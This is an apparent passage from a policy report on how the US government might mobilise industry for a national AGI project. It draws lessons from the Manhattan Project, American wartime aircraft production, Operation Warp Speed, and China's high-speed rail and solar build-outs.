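In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended above all a "Manhattan Project-like program" for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI that can match people at nearly all mental work. The commission wanted AI and cloud companies to get long-term government contracts and their purchases to get DX ratings, the highest priority level, but it didn't ask Congress to merge the companies.

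Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, had gone further that June in his essay series *Situational Awareness*. He predicted that the government would be running some kind of AGI project by 2027 or 2028, with the main research team in a secure location and the leading companies and cloud providers taking part. He argued that start-ups couldn't protect such a powerful technology from Chinese spies and that the government wouldn't leave them in charge of it.

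The Manhattan Project is a good precedent for speed. The US Army took over the work in 1942 and tested an atomic bomb in July 1945. The project could claim scarce materials under a wartime priority rating called AAA. At its peak it cost 0.4 percent of GDP, about $122 billion a year in today's economy, according to Berg and Ho. The Apollo program reached twice that share. But Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta expect to invest about six times the Manhattan Project figure in 2026, so money would no longer be a national project's main contribution.

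The comparison with the Manhattan Project also fails as an argument for merging companies. No private company was close to building a bomb in 1942, whereas several can already train frontier models. And the project pursued several methods at once, building plants for different ways of enriching uranium while also producing plutonium, because nobody knew which would work in time.

Competing AI companies provide similar insurance. Suppose, using invented numbers, that three companies could each train a new model in four months, and a pooled project could do it in a month and a half. Each run has a 30 percent chance of failing and having to start again. If the failures were unrelated, all three separate runs would fail only 2.7 percent of the time, so the first success would take about 4.1 months on average. The pooled project would average 2.1 months. Accounting for failures shrinks its advantage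 from two and a half months to two, and a slow merger could easily take that long. Companies using similar methods might fail for the same reason, which would make the insurance less useful.

The research group Forethought makes the most detailed case against centralizing in *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), though it stresses how unsure it is. Combining chips would speed up American development, but more bureaucracy and less innovation could slow it down. China might respond by centralizing too, or by blockading Taiwan to cut off chips.

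Forethought partly disagrees with Aschenbrenner on security. A single project would have fewer systems to defend and could use the government's best protection. It would also attract more serious attacks, perhaps before its defenses were ready, and if it grew large enough, it could give spies more people and buildings to target. The government could instead impose strict security on several companies. That would weaken the argument for a merger, although the companies would have to accept the burden.

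Forethought worries most about concentrated power. With only one project, no competitor would have the knowledge and motive to expose its abuses, and a small group could more easily use it to seize control of the country. Congress could require outside checks or let other companies sell services based on the project's models, but the project might ignore those rules once it became powerful enough. Forethought's best guess is that centralizing would do more harm than good. *AI centralization and the One Ring*, a deliberately one-sided essay, raises similar fears but accepts that separate developers might find it harder to agree on high safety standards.

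These objections are strongest against a permanent merger. A fixed-term contract to use several companies' chips for one training run, while their research teams stay separate, would avoid many of them and still provide most of the gain in speed.

By December 2026 the US government had chosen neither a merger nor a crash program, and the Genesis Mission left the companies independent. The dates in Aschenbrenner's prediction haven't arrived yet, and the collapse of a treaty with China is the kind of shock that could make the prediction come true.

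## What does the conversion of American industry in the Second World War show?

American factories built 921 warplanes in 1939 and more than 95,000 in 1944, according to Air & Space's *300,000 Airplanes*. American industry's wartime conversion from civilian work is the usual evidence that Washington can command companies quickly. But the increase took five years, including a long period of preparation before the United States entered the war, and some of the best-known government controls came too late to explain much of it.

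### Foreign orders and new factories

Britain and France paid for the start of the expansion. They ordered more than 1,500 American planes between spring 1938 and the outbreak of war in September 1939, and a year later Britain's planned purchases had passed 14,000. American manufacturers enlarged their plants to fill these orders and roughly quadrupled the country's capacity to build aircraft engines. The official air force history, *The Army Air Forces in World War II*, estimates that British and French money brought forward the peak of American aircraft production by as much as a year.

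The War Department's own plans helped less. Its officers had surveyed about 20,000 plants and earmarked half of them for particular weapons, but they had no authority to place orders based on those earmarks, and they had planned for a much smaller war. Their better idea was the "educational order," a small contract that let a company learn to make a weapon before the military needed large numbers of it. The department had asked for such orders since 1927, but Congress did not authorize them until 1938, and most of the air force's share of the money came in 1941.

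In May 1940, as German armies advanced through France, President Roosevelt called for 50,000 planes a year. Aircraft makers refused to sign contracts. Congress had just cut their maximum profit on aircraft from 12 to 8 percent of cost, and the companies feared owning empty factories if the emergency passed. Seven weeks after Congress provided $400 million for 4,000 planes, the War Department had signed contracts for 33. In October Congress replaced the profit limit with a tax on excess profits and let companies write off new plants against tax over five years instead of 16 to 20. Some manufacturers with plenty of British orders still held back.

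Floor space in aircraft, engine and propeller plants grew from 9.5 million square feet at the start of 1939 to 25.5 million two years later, and exceeded 167 million in 1943 (Gropman 1996, *Mobilizing U.S. Industry in World War II*). Manufacturers also needed machine tools, the machines that cut and shape metal, which were the scarcest item in 1941.

This work produced few finished weapons before Japan attacked Pearl Harbor in December 1941. Field (2025), in *The economic consequences of U.S. mobilization for the Second World War*, calculates that factories had by then completed only one in 12 of the planes they would build between 1940 and the end of the war. The government had spent barely 5 percent of what it would spend on defense in that period.

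### How the Defense Plant Corporation worked

In August 1940, while Congress was still debating the tax change, the government set up the Defense Plant Corporation under the Reconstruction Finance Corporation, a federal lender created during the Depression. Many companies and banks refused to risk their own money on war plants even after Congress acted, so the government paid for most of the plants. When the military asked for a plant, the corporation paid for it, kept the title and leased it to a private company, which ran it and could buy it after the war. The corporation spent more than $9 billion on 2,300 projects, according to PBS's *Brother, Can You Spare A Billion?*, and ended the war owning 10 to 12 percent of the nation's industrial capacity, according to SNAC's *Defense Plant Corporation*. Together, the corporation and other federal programs covered almost 90 percent of the cost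 of expanding aircraft production.

According to an article in American Affairs, companies accepted these leases because the government took the risk that a plant would be worthless in peacetime, while the company took the risk of running it badly. The same arrangement could suit an AI rebuild, where investors would fear another treaty. In the invented example above, a $30 billion cluster earns $10 billion a year for five years, with a 50 percent chance that a new cap closes it after one. If the government owned the cluster and collected all the earnings, it would gain $20 billion without a cap and lose $20 billion with one, so on average it would break even before paying the operator. A purchase guarantee would cost the government $10 billion on average, because the company would keep the profit if there were no cap.

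### Who was in charge?

Roosevelt took almost four years to find an agency that could settle arguments over production.

| Created | Agency | What it could do |
|---|---|---|
| August 1939 | War Resources Board | Wrote a mobilization plan; Roosevelt dissolved it in November |
| May 1940 | National Defense Advisory Commission | Advised him, with no chairman and no authority |
| January 1941 | Office of Production Management | Set some priorities, but had little control over civilian production |
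| August 1941 | Supply Priorities and Allocations Board | Cut civilian production, but opponents could appeal to the president |
| January 1942 | War Production Board | Could compel companies to take orders and requisition property, but left weapons buying to the military |
| May 1943 | Office of War Mobilization | Settled disputes between agencies with the president's full support |

The argument over cars shows how much Pearl Harbor changed. In July 1941 Leon Henderson, who oversaw prices and civilian supply, ordered car makers to cut future production because they were using steel that the military needed. The businessmen in the Office of Production Management objected, and in August Roosevelt gave them control of civilian supply. Officials agreed on a partial cut later that year. After Pearl Harbor, the new War Production Board stopped civilian car production altogether, and the last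 car left the line on February 10, 1942, nine weeks after the attack. During the war the car industry made more than half of the country's aircraft engines and about 80 percent of its tanks and tank parts.

### Why priority ratings failed

Officials first tried to direct materials with priority ratings, the forerunners of today's rated orders under the DPA. A factory had to fill an A-1 order before an A-2 order. But no official wanted to take the blame for a late project, so nearly everything got an A-1, and contractors passed that rating on to their own suppliers. A mill that could roll 100 tons of steel a month but had A-1 orders for 150 couldn't use the ratings to decide which customers should wait. Officials divided A-1 into ten grades, from A-1-a to A-1-j, and then added AA and AAA above them.

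They also didn't know how much material they needed. The military estimated that an army of four million would use 25,000 tons of copper in two years, but the true figure was nearly a million tons. In mid-1942 the War Production Board made about 25,000 contractors report their needs and stocks under a new Production Requirements Plan. During an earlier voluntary trial, companies had complained, "Do you want arms or reports?", according to Time's *Last Chance for Purp* (1942). The board had too few trained staff to process all the forms.

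It announced a simpler system, the Controlled Materials Plan, in November 1942. The plan covered only steel, copper and aluminum, and worked in four steps:

1. Each large user, such as the Army, the Navy or the office that supplied the Allies, told the board how much metal it needed.
2. The board compared the requests with expected production and gave each user a fixed allotment.
3. The user divided its allotment among its main contractors, who divided theirs among suppliers.
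4. Each order to a mill carried an allotment number, which worked like a ration ticket.

The board started with seven such users and had 14 by August 1943, according to the U.S. Naval Institute (1943). In the last quarter of that year, the users asked for 19.6 million tons of carbon steel, over a quarter more than the expected supply, and the board allotted 16.9 million. Unlike a rating, an allotment forced the Army to decide which of its own projects to cut. Anyone who cheated could face a year in prison and a $10,000 fine, which is still the maximum fine under the DPA.

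### Did the plan speed up production?

When the Controlled Materials Plan became compulsory in July 1943, after a trial that began in April, munitions output had already reached 86 percent of its wartime peak, according to monthly figures in *The Paradox of Planning* (Landon-Lane and Rockoff, 1996). Many historians have treated the plan as the turning point because munitions output nearly doubled between 1942 and 1943. But the paper's statistical tests indicate that total output began growing faster in January 1942 and slowed in late 1943 or early 1944. Only ammunition output sped up between those dates, in February 1943, before the trial began.

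The metals were also becoming less scarce. Copper production peaked in June 1943 and aluminum production in October, because customers were ordering less. In the third quarter, the large users passed on only 93 percent of the carbon steel they had been allotted, which suggests they were not desperate for it.

Landon-Lane and Rockoff think weapons were slow to appear mainly because factories take time to build. The dates support this explanation, since spending on new plants peaked in the third quarter of 1942, before the board had announced its plan. Building factories and machine tools had been the critical path, and that work was mostly finished when the government got proper control of the metals.

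Command was still useful. The government restricted civilian use of aluminum, copper and building materials in 1941, and its order to stop making cars freed factories and workers within weeks. The jump in January 1942 came just after Pearl Harbor and just before car production ended, so we can't tell from the figures how much of it came from those orders and how much from new contracts and public determination.

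### Willow Run

Ford's bomber plant at Willow Run, Michigan, shows how long a capable company can take to convert. The government wanted Ford to make parts for the B-24, a four-engine bomber. Ford instead proposed to build whole planes on a moving line, as it did with cars, in a main building more than a mile long, according to The Henry Ford's *Willow Run Bomber Plant*. The plan was to build one bomber an hour.

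Ford assembled only 56 B-24s in 1942, according to SlashGear's *Which Planes Did Ford Make During WW2*, and the air force accepted 24 of its planes that year. The table compares Ford with Consolidated, the company that designed the B-24, using the air force's figures from *Aircraft and Equipment*.

| Year | All military aircraft | B-24s, Consolidated in San Diego | B-24s, Ford at Willow Run |
|---|---|---|---|
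| 1940 | 6,028 | 7 | 0 |
| 1941 | 19,445 | 169 | 0 |
| 1942 | 47,675 | 1,123 | 24 |
| 1943 | 85,433 | 2,345 | 1,291 |
| 1944 | 95,272 | 2,450 | 3,991 |

In February 1943, members of a Senate committee under Harry Truman blamed delays at Ford's Willow Run bomber plant on a shortage of workers and changes in the bomber's design, according to Northern Advocate's *Delay In Willow Run Production* (1943). More than 10,000 employees had left since the previous summer, half of them for the armed forces, and about 30,000 remained. The design changes hurt Ford particularly badly because a car maker invests in expensive tools that stamp out the same part thousands of times, and it has to replace or alter them if the part changes. Edsel Ford, the company's president, promised the senators that the plant would make 20 bombers a day before the end of the year. It averaged between three and four a day over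 1943.

By March 1944, well over a year late, Willow Run had reached one bomber every 63 minutes, according to The Henry Ford's *6,000th B-24 Bomber at Ford Motor Company Willow Run Plant*. It built 8,685 bombers in all, including 1,893 shipped as kits for other plants to assemble. By September 1944 Ford was aiming for 650 a month, but the government then cut its order sharply because it wanted the newer B-29 for the war against Japan.

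Ford's method worked extremely well once the war had lasted long enough. In a race that ended in 1942 or even 1943, the government would have done better to give every available worker and machine tool to Consolidated. This supports the case above for giving pooled chips to one existing AI team.

### The historians' dispute

Arthur Herman's *Freedom's Forge* (2012) credits businessmen such as William Knudsen, who left the presidency of General Motors to organize war production. Mark Wilson's *Destructive Creation* (2016) emphasizes public money, government-owned plants and close military supervision, and argues that business leaders later played these down to win support for private enterprise. An article in *American Affairs* also rejects the claim that patriotic industrialists achieved the conversion on their own.

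Wilson is more convincing than Herman about who paid. According to White's *Financing Industrial Expansion for War*, the government directly financed about two-thirds of the roughly $25 billion spent on industrial facilities. But Herman is right that officials couldn't have run the plants, and the War Production Board relied on executives from industry. The contract dispute of 1940 fits both accounts, since the companies had skills that the government couldn't replace and used them to bargain for better terms.

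In *The decline of US manufacturing productivity between 1941 and 1948*, Field (2023) questions whether the conversion was efficient. He measures total factor productivity, which is output relative to the labor and capital used. He finds that in American manufacturing it grew by about 3 percent a year from 1929 to 1941, then fell by 3.7 percent a year until 1944. At that rate, factories in 1944 got about a tenth less output from the same labor and capital than in 1941.

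Workers at almost every war plant got faster with practice, but companies kept switching to products they had never made. A plant that had just mastered one bomber became slow again when it started on the next. Shortages also left workers and machines waiting for parts.

The wartime productivity figures are uncertain because nobody knows how to compare the value of different weapons. A B-29 cost about three times as much as a B-24. If it was worth three B-24s, the price of bombing capacity had not changed, but if it was worth only two, that price had risen by half and productivity looks much worse. Field therefore puts more weight on 1941 and 1948, when factories mostly made civilian goods. He finds that productivity fell by 1.4 percent a year between them, though the economist Robert Gordon remains unconvinced.

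Output rose enormously despite lower productivity, because the United States used far more people, machines and hours. This suggests that a government could speed up an AI rebuild by accepting waste, provided it had spare resources.

### How well does the comparison with AI hold?

The United States had spare workers when it began to rearm. About 8.1 million Americans were unemployed in 1940, and 670,000 in 1944, according to Gropman. A war plant could hire a farmhand and teach him one task on the line. An AI mobilization would need electricians, whose apprenticeships usually take four or five years, and researchers who know how to train a frontier model, of whom there are few. Willow Run ran short of workers even though its jobs were much easier to learn. The government couldn't just assign civilians to war plants. Roosevelt asked Congress for a national service law in 1944 and 1945, but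 Congress never passed one.

Chip factories are much harder to convert than car plants. A factory that makes chips for cars or washing machines lacks the equipment to print advanced AI chips, so ordering it to switch would achieve nothing for years. But a data center with suitable chips and fast connections could switch from serving customers to training a new model far more easily than Ford switched to bombers. The closest equivalent of stopping car production would be ordering data centers to stop serving some customers.

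Another difference is that American industry began preparing years before Pearl Harbor. Monthly aircraft production peaked in March 1944, 27 months after the attack but almost six years after the first large foreign orders. A treaty like the draft described earlier would prohibit much of the equivalent preparation for AI, and an educational order for a frontier model would itself violate it. Existing data centers could still give the country a head start, as the enlarged aircraft plants did in 1941.

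Command over industry also depends on public consent. Before Pearl Harbor, the Senate Finance Committee approved the five-year tax write-off by just 11 votes to 10, and Roosevelt would not force car makers to stop making cars. He could force them afterwards because the attack had killed more than 2,000 Americans in one morning. A treaty might collapse amid nothing more than disputed inspection reports, and many voters already oppose data centers near their homes. A president would then be closer to Roosevelt's position in 1940, when aircraft makers held out for more than three months to get better terms. Today's hyperscalers could hold out longer because they need the government's money much less.

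## What does Operation Warp Speed show?

In 2020 the US government organized a much faster industrial program. On May 15 the Trump administration announced Operation Warp Speed, through which the Defense Department and the Department of Health and Human Services would help companies develop, make and deliver Covid-19 vaccines. Researchers had already started work in January and begun testing vaccines on people by the end of March. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorized the first vaccine on December 11, 210 days after the announcement, and the company that made it had taken no federal money for development. Vaccines usually take years to develop, so the program is an obvious model for how Washington could speed up another technology, but it accounts for only part of the speed.

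### Overlapping steps and six vaccines

Drug companies normally test a vaccine on animals, then on people in three increasingly large trials, and build up production only when they know it works. This order limits their losses because they can stop after a failure, before paying for the most expensive steps. Warp Speed put much of the financial risk on the government so that companies could overlap the steps.

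*Operation Warp Speed* (2021), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, describes a company that took three weeks to review data from its second trial before starting the third. That review would normally take six months. Companies also began mass production during the trials, which meant doses would be ready on the day the FDA authorized a vaccine but worthless if the vaccine failed.

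Officials chose six of about 100 possible vaccines. The six used three technologies, two of which had never produced a vaccine licensed in the United States. One of those two was messenger RNA (mRNA), which gives the body's cells instructions for making a harmless piece of the virus. The third technology was older and slower but proven, so the program did not depend on any single approach.

The sums in the table come from the list of federal contracts in Bown's *Covid-19 vaccine supply chains and the Defense Production Act* (2022).

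| Company | Technology | Contracts, February–November 2020 | FDA authorization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderna | mRNA | $2.5 billion | December 18, 2020 |
| Sanofi and GSK | Protein | $2.1 billion | None by end of 2021 |
| Johnson & Johnson | Modified cold virus | $2.0 billion | February 27, 2021 |
| Pfizer and BioNTech | mRNA | $1.95 billion | December 11, 2020 |
| Novavax | Protein | $1.7 billion | None by end of 2021 |
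| AstraZeneca | Modified cold virus | $1.6 billion | None by end of 2021 |

The three companies without an authorization had contracts worth more than $5 billion. Nobody could have known in advance which vaccines would succeed, so that money was not necessarily wasted. Bown cites an economic model suggesting that the government should have spent more than three times as much and backed 27 vaccines. He also finds that officials kept their promises to the companies whose vaccines didn't succeed. Some governments had withdrawn vaccine funding when the swine flu pandemic of 2009–2010 faded, which may have made companies more cautious the next time. AI companies might become similarly cautious after a treaty.

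Two people ran the program day to day. Moncef Slaoui, a former drug company executive, led the science, and Gustave Perna, an Army general, managed operations. The Army Corps of Engineers oversaw the expansion of factories, military planes fetched equipment from Europe, and 16 Defense Department staff filled in as quality inspectors at two plants. This arrangement was much simpler than Roosevelt's succession of war agencies.

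Officials also avoided most of the usual contracting rules. About $8.8 billion of the roughly $13 billion they had committed by the end of 2020 went through other transaction agreements, the flexible contracts described earlier. In return for speed, the government accepted weak rights over the vaccines. Five of the six companies agreed to let the government have someone else make their vaccine if they abandoned it, according to GAO's *COVID-19* (2021). The government could not do so if a company only had production problems or raised its price.

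### Pfizer and Moderna

Pfizer wanted the government to buy its vaccine but not to fund its development. In July 2020 the government agreed to buy 100 million doses for $1.95 billion and to pay only on delivery, after FDA authorization. Pfizer paid for its own trials and made room in its plants by moving production of some older products to outside manufacturers. It refused a priority rating and kept federal staff out of day-to-day production. The vaccine still had some public financing through Pfizer's German partner, BioNTech, which received €475 million from the European Union and the German government.

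Moderna was a start-up that had never sold a product. The government gave it $430 million in April 2020 for trials and other development work, and added more over the summer. In August it ordered 100 million doses at $12.25 each and agreed to pay in stages, before authorization. Moderna would earn another $3 a dose if the FDA authorized the vaccine by January 31, 2021. Contract manufacturers made most of the vaccine.

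The FDA authorized Pfizer's and Moderna's vaccines a week apart. By the end of February 2021, American plants had supplied 55 million doses of Moderna's vaccine and 48 million of Pfizer's. Federal money had let Moderna, a start-up, keep up with one of the world's largest drug companies, while Pfizer had needed little more than a guaranteed sale. In an AI rebuild, Amazon and Alphabet would be closer to Pfizer's position, and a small developer or equipment maker closer to Moderna's.

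The disadvantage of Pfizer's contract was that officials knew little about the company's production. The contract projected 40 million doses by the end of 2020, and in late summer Pfizer raised its forecast to 50 million, according to NPR's *The U.S. Paid Billions To Get Enough COVID Vaccines Last Fall* (2021). On November 10, Health Secretary Alex Azar said on television that Pfizer would deliver about 20 million doses a month. Pfizer delivered 16 million by the end of the year. The contract's dates were "estimated", and it gave officials no clear right to check the reasons for a delay. Pfizer told NPR that it had been open throughout, and blamed the shortfall on slow supplies of raw materials and a late trial result.

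Having federal staff on site didn't prevent failures either. Defense Department inspectors were working at an Emergent BioSolutions plant when poor manufacturing practices shut it down for four months starting in March 2021. About 300 million doses of the Johnson & Johnson and AstraZeneca vaccines reportedly had to be destroyed because they were contaminated or had expired.

### How far did it miss the target?

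The official goal was 300 million doses, with the first available by January 2021. At the launch, Slaoui spoke of "a few hundred million doses" by the end of 2020, and Axios' *Federal watchdog finds lack of data, resources impede COVID response* (2021) treated the full 300 million as a promise for January. The program had shipped 12.4 million by December 30. Its contracts with Pfizer and Moderna had projected only 55 million by then, so officials could have known since the summer that they would miss the larger figure.

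Companies had released 63.7 million doses by the end of January and 226 million by March 29. At that spring's pace of 24 million a week, they would have passed 300 million in the second half of April. The program was three to four months late on the strictest reading of its goal, although its first doses arrived on time under the official wording.

The program had trouble getting doses to patients as well as producing them. Law360's *Watchdog 'Deeply Troubled' By Gaps In Feds' Vaccine Rollout* reports that clinics had given only 2.8 million of the 12.4 million doses shipped by December 30, although officials had wanted to vaccinate 20 million people by then. States had too little information about how many doses to expect and when. An AI program could make the same mistake by rushing chips to a site whose cooling or power wasn't ready.

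The United States also lost its early lead in production. The European Union had made more of these vaccines by May 2021, and India had by June. The US government had ordered enough for Americans, and Bown points out that companies had little reason to build extra plants that would stand idle after the pandemic. Losing such a lead matters less in a race to train one model, where the first success counts for more than total output.

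### What the rated orders did

By December 2020 officials had put DPA priority ratings on 18 supply contracts. Staff at one vaccine plant told GAO that they were waiting 4 to 12 weeks for materials that, before the pandemic, had usually shipped within a week. By March 2021 most of the companies said shortages weren't holding them back, and they generally credited the ratings with keeping supplies coming.

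Some of that speed came from diverting manufacturing capacity from drugs that other patients needed. A rated order forced Catalent, which bottled vaccines for Moderna and Johnson & Johnson, to break a contract to bottle Tepezza, a drug for thyroid eye disease. Officials told GAO that the ratings were starting to crowd out makers of other life-saving medicines and the seasonal flu vaccine. Johnson & Johnson's representatives warned that the ratings might also encourage needless stockpiling. The health department replied that worldwide demand was the main cause of the shortages.

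The ratings couldn't settle disputes among the vaccine makers, because their contracts had the same priority level. The head of MilliporeSigma, a major supplier, said he was talking almost daily with "colonels and majors" about who should get scarce materials. Pfizer had no rating until December 22, when it accepted one after running short of supplies. Bown suggests that the priority given to Pfizer's competitors may have contributed to the shortage.

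Ratings also did little to increase supply. Sellers can't charge more for a rated order, so they had less reason to invest in new capacity. The government could have paid for that capacity directly, but FreightWaves reports that it spent far less on equipment and supplies than on the vaccines, which received more than $18 billion. In an AI rebuild, makers of transformers and switchgear would be in the same position as these suppliers.

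### Would an AI rebuild have the same advantages?

Warp Speed depended on earlier research. Scientists had studied related coronaviruses since the SARS outbreak of 2003 and knew which part of the virus to target. In 2013 the Pentagon's research agency awarded Moderna a grant of up to $24.6 million for its mRNA technology, and government scientists later helped design the company's Covid vaccine. All six companies could use experience from earlier vaccines to shorten their tests.

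AI developers would start with an even stronger record than the vaccine makers had, because they have already trained frontier models, while nobody had licensed an mRNA vaccine before 2020. They would lose much of this advantage if a long-lasting treaty broke up their teams.

The vaccine program also relied on existing factories, and even these could be slow to convert. In March 2021 the government arranged for Merck to help make Johnson & Johnson's vaccine. Merck took seven months to start bottling it, and a second Merck plant that was supposed to make the active ingredient produced none that year. Large transformers and new chip factories take even longer to build. AI companies would be about as ready as Pfizer was if a treaty left the clusters running, but if it destroyed the chips and their supply chain, federal money could not rebuild them in seven months.

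Vaccines were also easier to buy than a frontier model would be. The government could pay for each dose of a vaccine that the FDA had authorized. If a contract called for a model "as capable as the best", the parties would likely argue about what that meant, and a developer might train its model to do well on the tests the contract specified. Officials could instead pay for the number of chips in operation, which is easy to count, but running many chips doesn't guarantee a good model.

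The FDA could speed up its work because it was the only agency whose approval the vaccines needed. In June 2020 it told companies how they could use data from similar vaccines, and its authorization covered the whole country. An AI data center may need approval from a county, a state and a utility, none of which has to follow a federal timetable.

Government funding would matter less in an AI mobilization than it did for vaccines in 2020. By mid-March 2021 the US government had committed at least $20 billion to the vaccines, an amount that Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta together now spend in about nine days.

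Paying for several options at once would work well for AI sites. Suppose, using invented numbers, that each site has a 50 percent chance of getting full power within a year. If the government prepares four sites and their delays are unrelated, the chance that at least one will have full power by then is 94 percent. The government would pay for four sets of halls and electrical equipment but only one set of chips, the most expensive part, because installers could take the chips to whichever site got power first.

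The sites would have to differ in the way the vaccines did. One might get its power from the grid, another from gas turbines, a third from fuel cells and a fourth through an old factory's existing connection. If all four were waiting for transformers from the same manufacturer, they would probably all be late.

### Proposals to copy it

The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, cited Warp Speed in a proposal for five-gigawatt AI clusters. IFP wanted a review of land where companies could build and an "AI infrastructure czar" to coordinate federal agencies. The proposal credits Warp Speed with producing the first Covid vaccine in nine months, more than ten times the normal speed. That gives the program too much credit, since the first vaccine was Pfizer's. When IFP made the proposal, five gigawatts was about 50 times the size of the largest AI cluster. It is now about five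 times the size, mostly because private companies have built so quickly.

An article in C3 News Magazine proposes paying developers in stages, as the government paid Moderna. The Energy Department would pay them for reaching each of five power milestones, starting with at least 5 megawatts after about six months. The last milestone, several gigawatts of generation, would take five to ten years, which is far too long for an AI race that might end within two.

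The Federation of American Scientists' *Speed Grid Connection Using ‘Smart AI Fast Lanes’ and Competitive Prizes* recommends that the government offer prizes for faster grid connections and copy Texas, which connects power plants first and deals with many of the resulting grid problems later. The median time from application to operation was still more than four years in Texas, compared with five in New York and over six and a half in California. The Texas median was about seven times as long as Operation Warp Speed took from launch to first authorization.

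The Trump administration has looked for private buyers to guarantee demand for electricity, as the government did for vaccines. The special power purchase that officials and the PJM governors called for in January 2026 would let technology companies bid for long-term electricity contracts, according to Energy Connects' *Trump Pushes for Emergency Power Auction to Support AI Boom* (2026). These contracts would give power plant builders an assured customer, as Pfizer had, but technology companies would pay instead of the government. Technology companies also promise to build, bring or buy the power they need and to pay for the equipment that delivers it, under a federal pledge described in the Department of Energy's *Powering America's AI Future*.

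The main objection to a publicly funded program is that households shouldn't pay for a rich industry's electricity. The America First Policy Institute's *Powering America's Future with Affordable, Reliable Electricity* (2026) argues that data centers should cover their own costs, though it finds no evidence that they have so far been a major cause of higher household rates. Pfizer's example supports this view, since Pfizer had enough money and an assured customer and didn't need the government to pay for development. After a treaty, however, AI companies might not have an assured customer, and many of their suppliers would need payment before they delivered anything, as Moderna did.

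## What do China's fast build-outs in solar power, rail and medical supplies show?

People who expect China to win a building race usually cite its high-speed trains, its solar panels and the hospitals it built in Wuhan in early 2020. China did build all of these quickly, but in different ways. A state monopoly built the railways, while private companies competing for customers and local subsidies built the solar industry. During the pandemic, officials got thousands of existing factories to make masks. China has also spent heavily on advanced chips for more than a decade, but progress there has been much slower.

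### High-speed rail

In 2004 China's cabinet approved a plan for 12,000 km of high-speed railway by 2020. The first line of the new network, from Beijing to Tianjin, opened in August 2008. By the end of 2025 China had 50,400 km of high-speed railway, according to Xinhua's *China's railway mileage tops 165,000 km* (2026). The table also gives earlier figures from the World Bank study *China's High-Speed Rail Development* (Lawrence, Bullock and Liu, 2019) and the railway company's plans from Yicai Global's *China State Railway Grows First-Half Earnings on Robust Demand, Lower Debt Ratio* (2026).

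| Period | High-speed line added | Average per year |
|---|---|---|
| 2008–2017 | 25,200 km | 2,500 km |
| 2018–2020 | 12,700 km | 4,200 km |
| 2021–2025 | 12,500 km | 2,500 km |
| Next five years (plan) | 10,000 km | 2,000 km |

A single rail line still takes years to build. The 120 km line from Beijing to Tianjin took about three years, and so did the 1,318 km line from Beijing to Shanghai. China opened so much track each year because it was building many lines at once.

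China also built its high-speed rail lines cheaply. Lawrence and colleagues put the average cost at 139 million yuan ($20.6 million) per kilometer for lines with a top speed of 350 km/h, and at 114 million yuan for 250 km/h. That is at least 40 percent less than in Europe. Chinese labor costs less, but Lawrence and colleagues also attribute much of the saving to standard designs and a steady stream of projects. Contractors cast bridge beams in mobile plants, then moved the plants and crews to the next line. Construction usually began less than a year after the feasibility study started.

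Until 2013 the Ministry of Railways planned the network, wrote the standards and ran almost all the trains. It set up a joint company with the province for each line, and the province often contributed the land as its share. Owning part of the line gave the province good reason to help finish it. Loans typically covered half the cost.

Chinese engineers built a high-speed train of their own, the China Star, which reached 321 km/h in a 2002 test but proved unreliable. In 2004 the railway minister, Liu Zhijun, decided to buy foreign technology instead. Foreign companies had to sign technology transfer agreements with Chinese manufacturers before they could bid, and the finished trains had to carry a Chinese trademark, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Chinese High-Speed Rail Leapfrog Development*. Alstom, Siemens, Bombardier and Kawasaki agreed to share their technology with China's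 two main train makers, as Lin describes in *International Technology Transfer and Domestic Innovation*. In October 2004, Kawasaki announced that it and a Chinese partner had won an order for 60 trains based on a Japanese Shinkansen (Kawasaki, 2004).

The ministry could set these terms because it was the only buyer in a market that four rivals badly wanted to enter. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission credits the network both to Beijing's political and financial commitment and to this technology transfer. China also had train factories, design institutes and some of the world's largest construction companies, and its existing lines were so crowded that passengers had trouble getting tickets. The government set the routes and technical standards and secured the credit, and an industry that already knew how to lay track built the lines.

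Building the railways so quickly caused problems. Beijing removed Liu in February 2011, and a court later gave him a suspended death sentence for corruption. In July 2011 two high-speed trains collided near Wenzhou, killing 40 people, and investigators blamed badly designed signal equipment. The state railway company owed 6.2 trillion yuan ($855 billion) by the end of 2024, according to press reports summarized by Chinascope. Only 5 percent of the high-speed network was profitable and at least 26 stations were idle, according to the same reports.

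That verdict is harsher than the World Bank's. Lawrence and colleagues estimated that the network as it stood in 2015 earned about 6 percent a year, roughly what the company paid to borrow. But many of the busiest routes were already open by then, so later lines have probably earned less. The company's debt has since fallen from 63.5 percent of its assets to 61.5 percent, the latest figure in Xinhua's *前三季度国铁集团实现营业总收入9143亿元* (2026).

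### Solar power

No single body ran the solar build-out the way the ministry ran the railways. Around 2010, Chinese solar companies were private and sold 90 percent of their output abroad. European governments then cut their subsidies, the United States imposed duties, and hundreds of the companies stopped operating. *China's Solar Industry Is in Upheaval*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes how Beijing rescued the industry with ambitious targets for solar power at home. Beijing also guaranteed solar plants a fixed price for their electricity, known as a feed-in tariff.

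In 2020 Xi Jinping promised that China would be carbon neutral before 2060. Local governments responded by offering solar manufacturers land, tax breaks and loans. Official figures for new solar capacity, in gigawatts, show what followed:

| Year | Added in China |
|---|---|
| 2019 | 30 |
| 2020 | 48 |
| 2021 | 55 |
| 2022 | 87 |
| 2023 | 217 |
| 2024 | 277 |
| 2025 | 315 |
| 2026 (forecast) | 180–240 |

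The forecast comes from Caixin Global's *China's New Solar Power Capacity to Drop for First Time* (2026).

Developers added about 93 gigawatts of solar capacity in May 2025 alone, more than in all of 2022. They rushed because projects connected from June 1 onward would have to sell their electricity at market prices, not because anyone had ordered them to. The deadline worked at least as well as an order would have, because the panels, installers and investors were already available.

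Government targets and subsidies created the demand for solar panels and many of the factories that make them, but companies improved the panels. TOPCon, a more efficient type of solar cell, went from 8 to 70 percent of the market in three years. Companies, most of them private, file over three-quarters of China's solar patent applications. By 2024 China was making 86 percent of the world's finished panels and more than 90 percent of the main components.

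The same competition produced a glut. Chinese factories can make about 1,400 gigawatts of panels a year, roughly double what the world installs, according to Chinascope's *China's Solar Industry Battles Severe Overcapacity Amid Calls for Structural Reform*. Panel prices fell by half in 2023 and by another quarter in 2024. The five largest companies cut more than 30 percent of their workers in 2024, and the listed companies lost an estimated 50 billion yuan or more in 2025, according to Caixin Global's *China's Solar Industry Enters Painful Reset* (2026).

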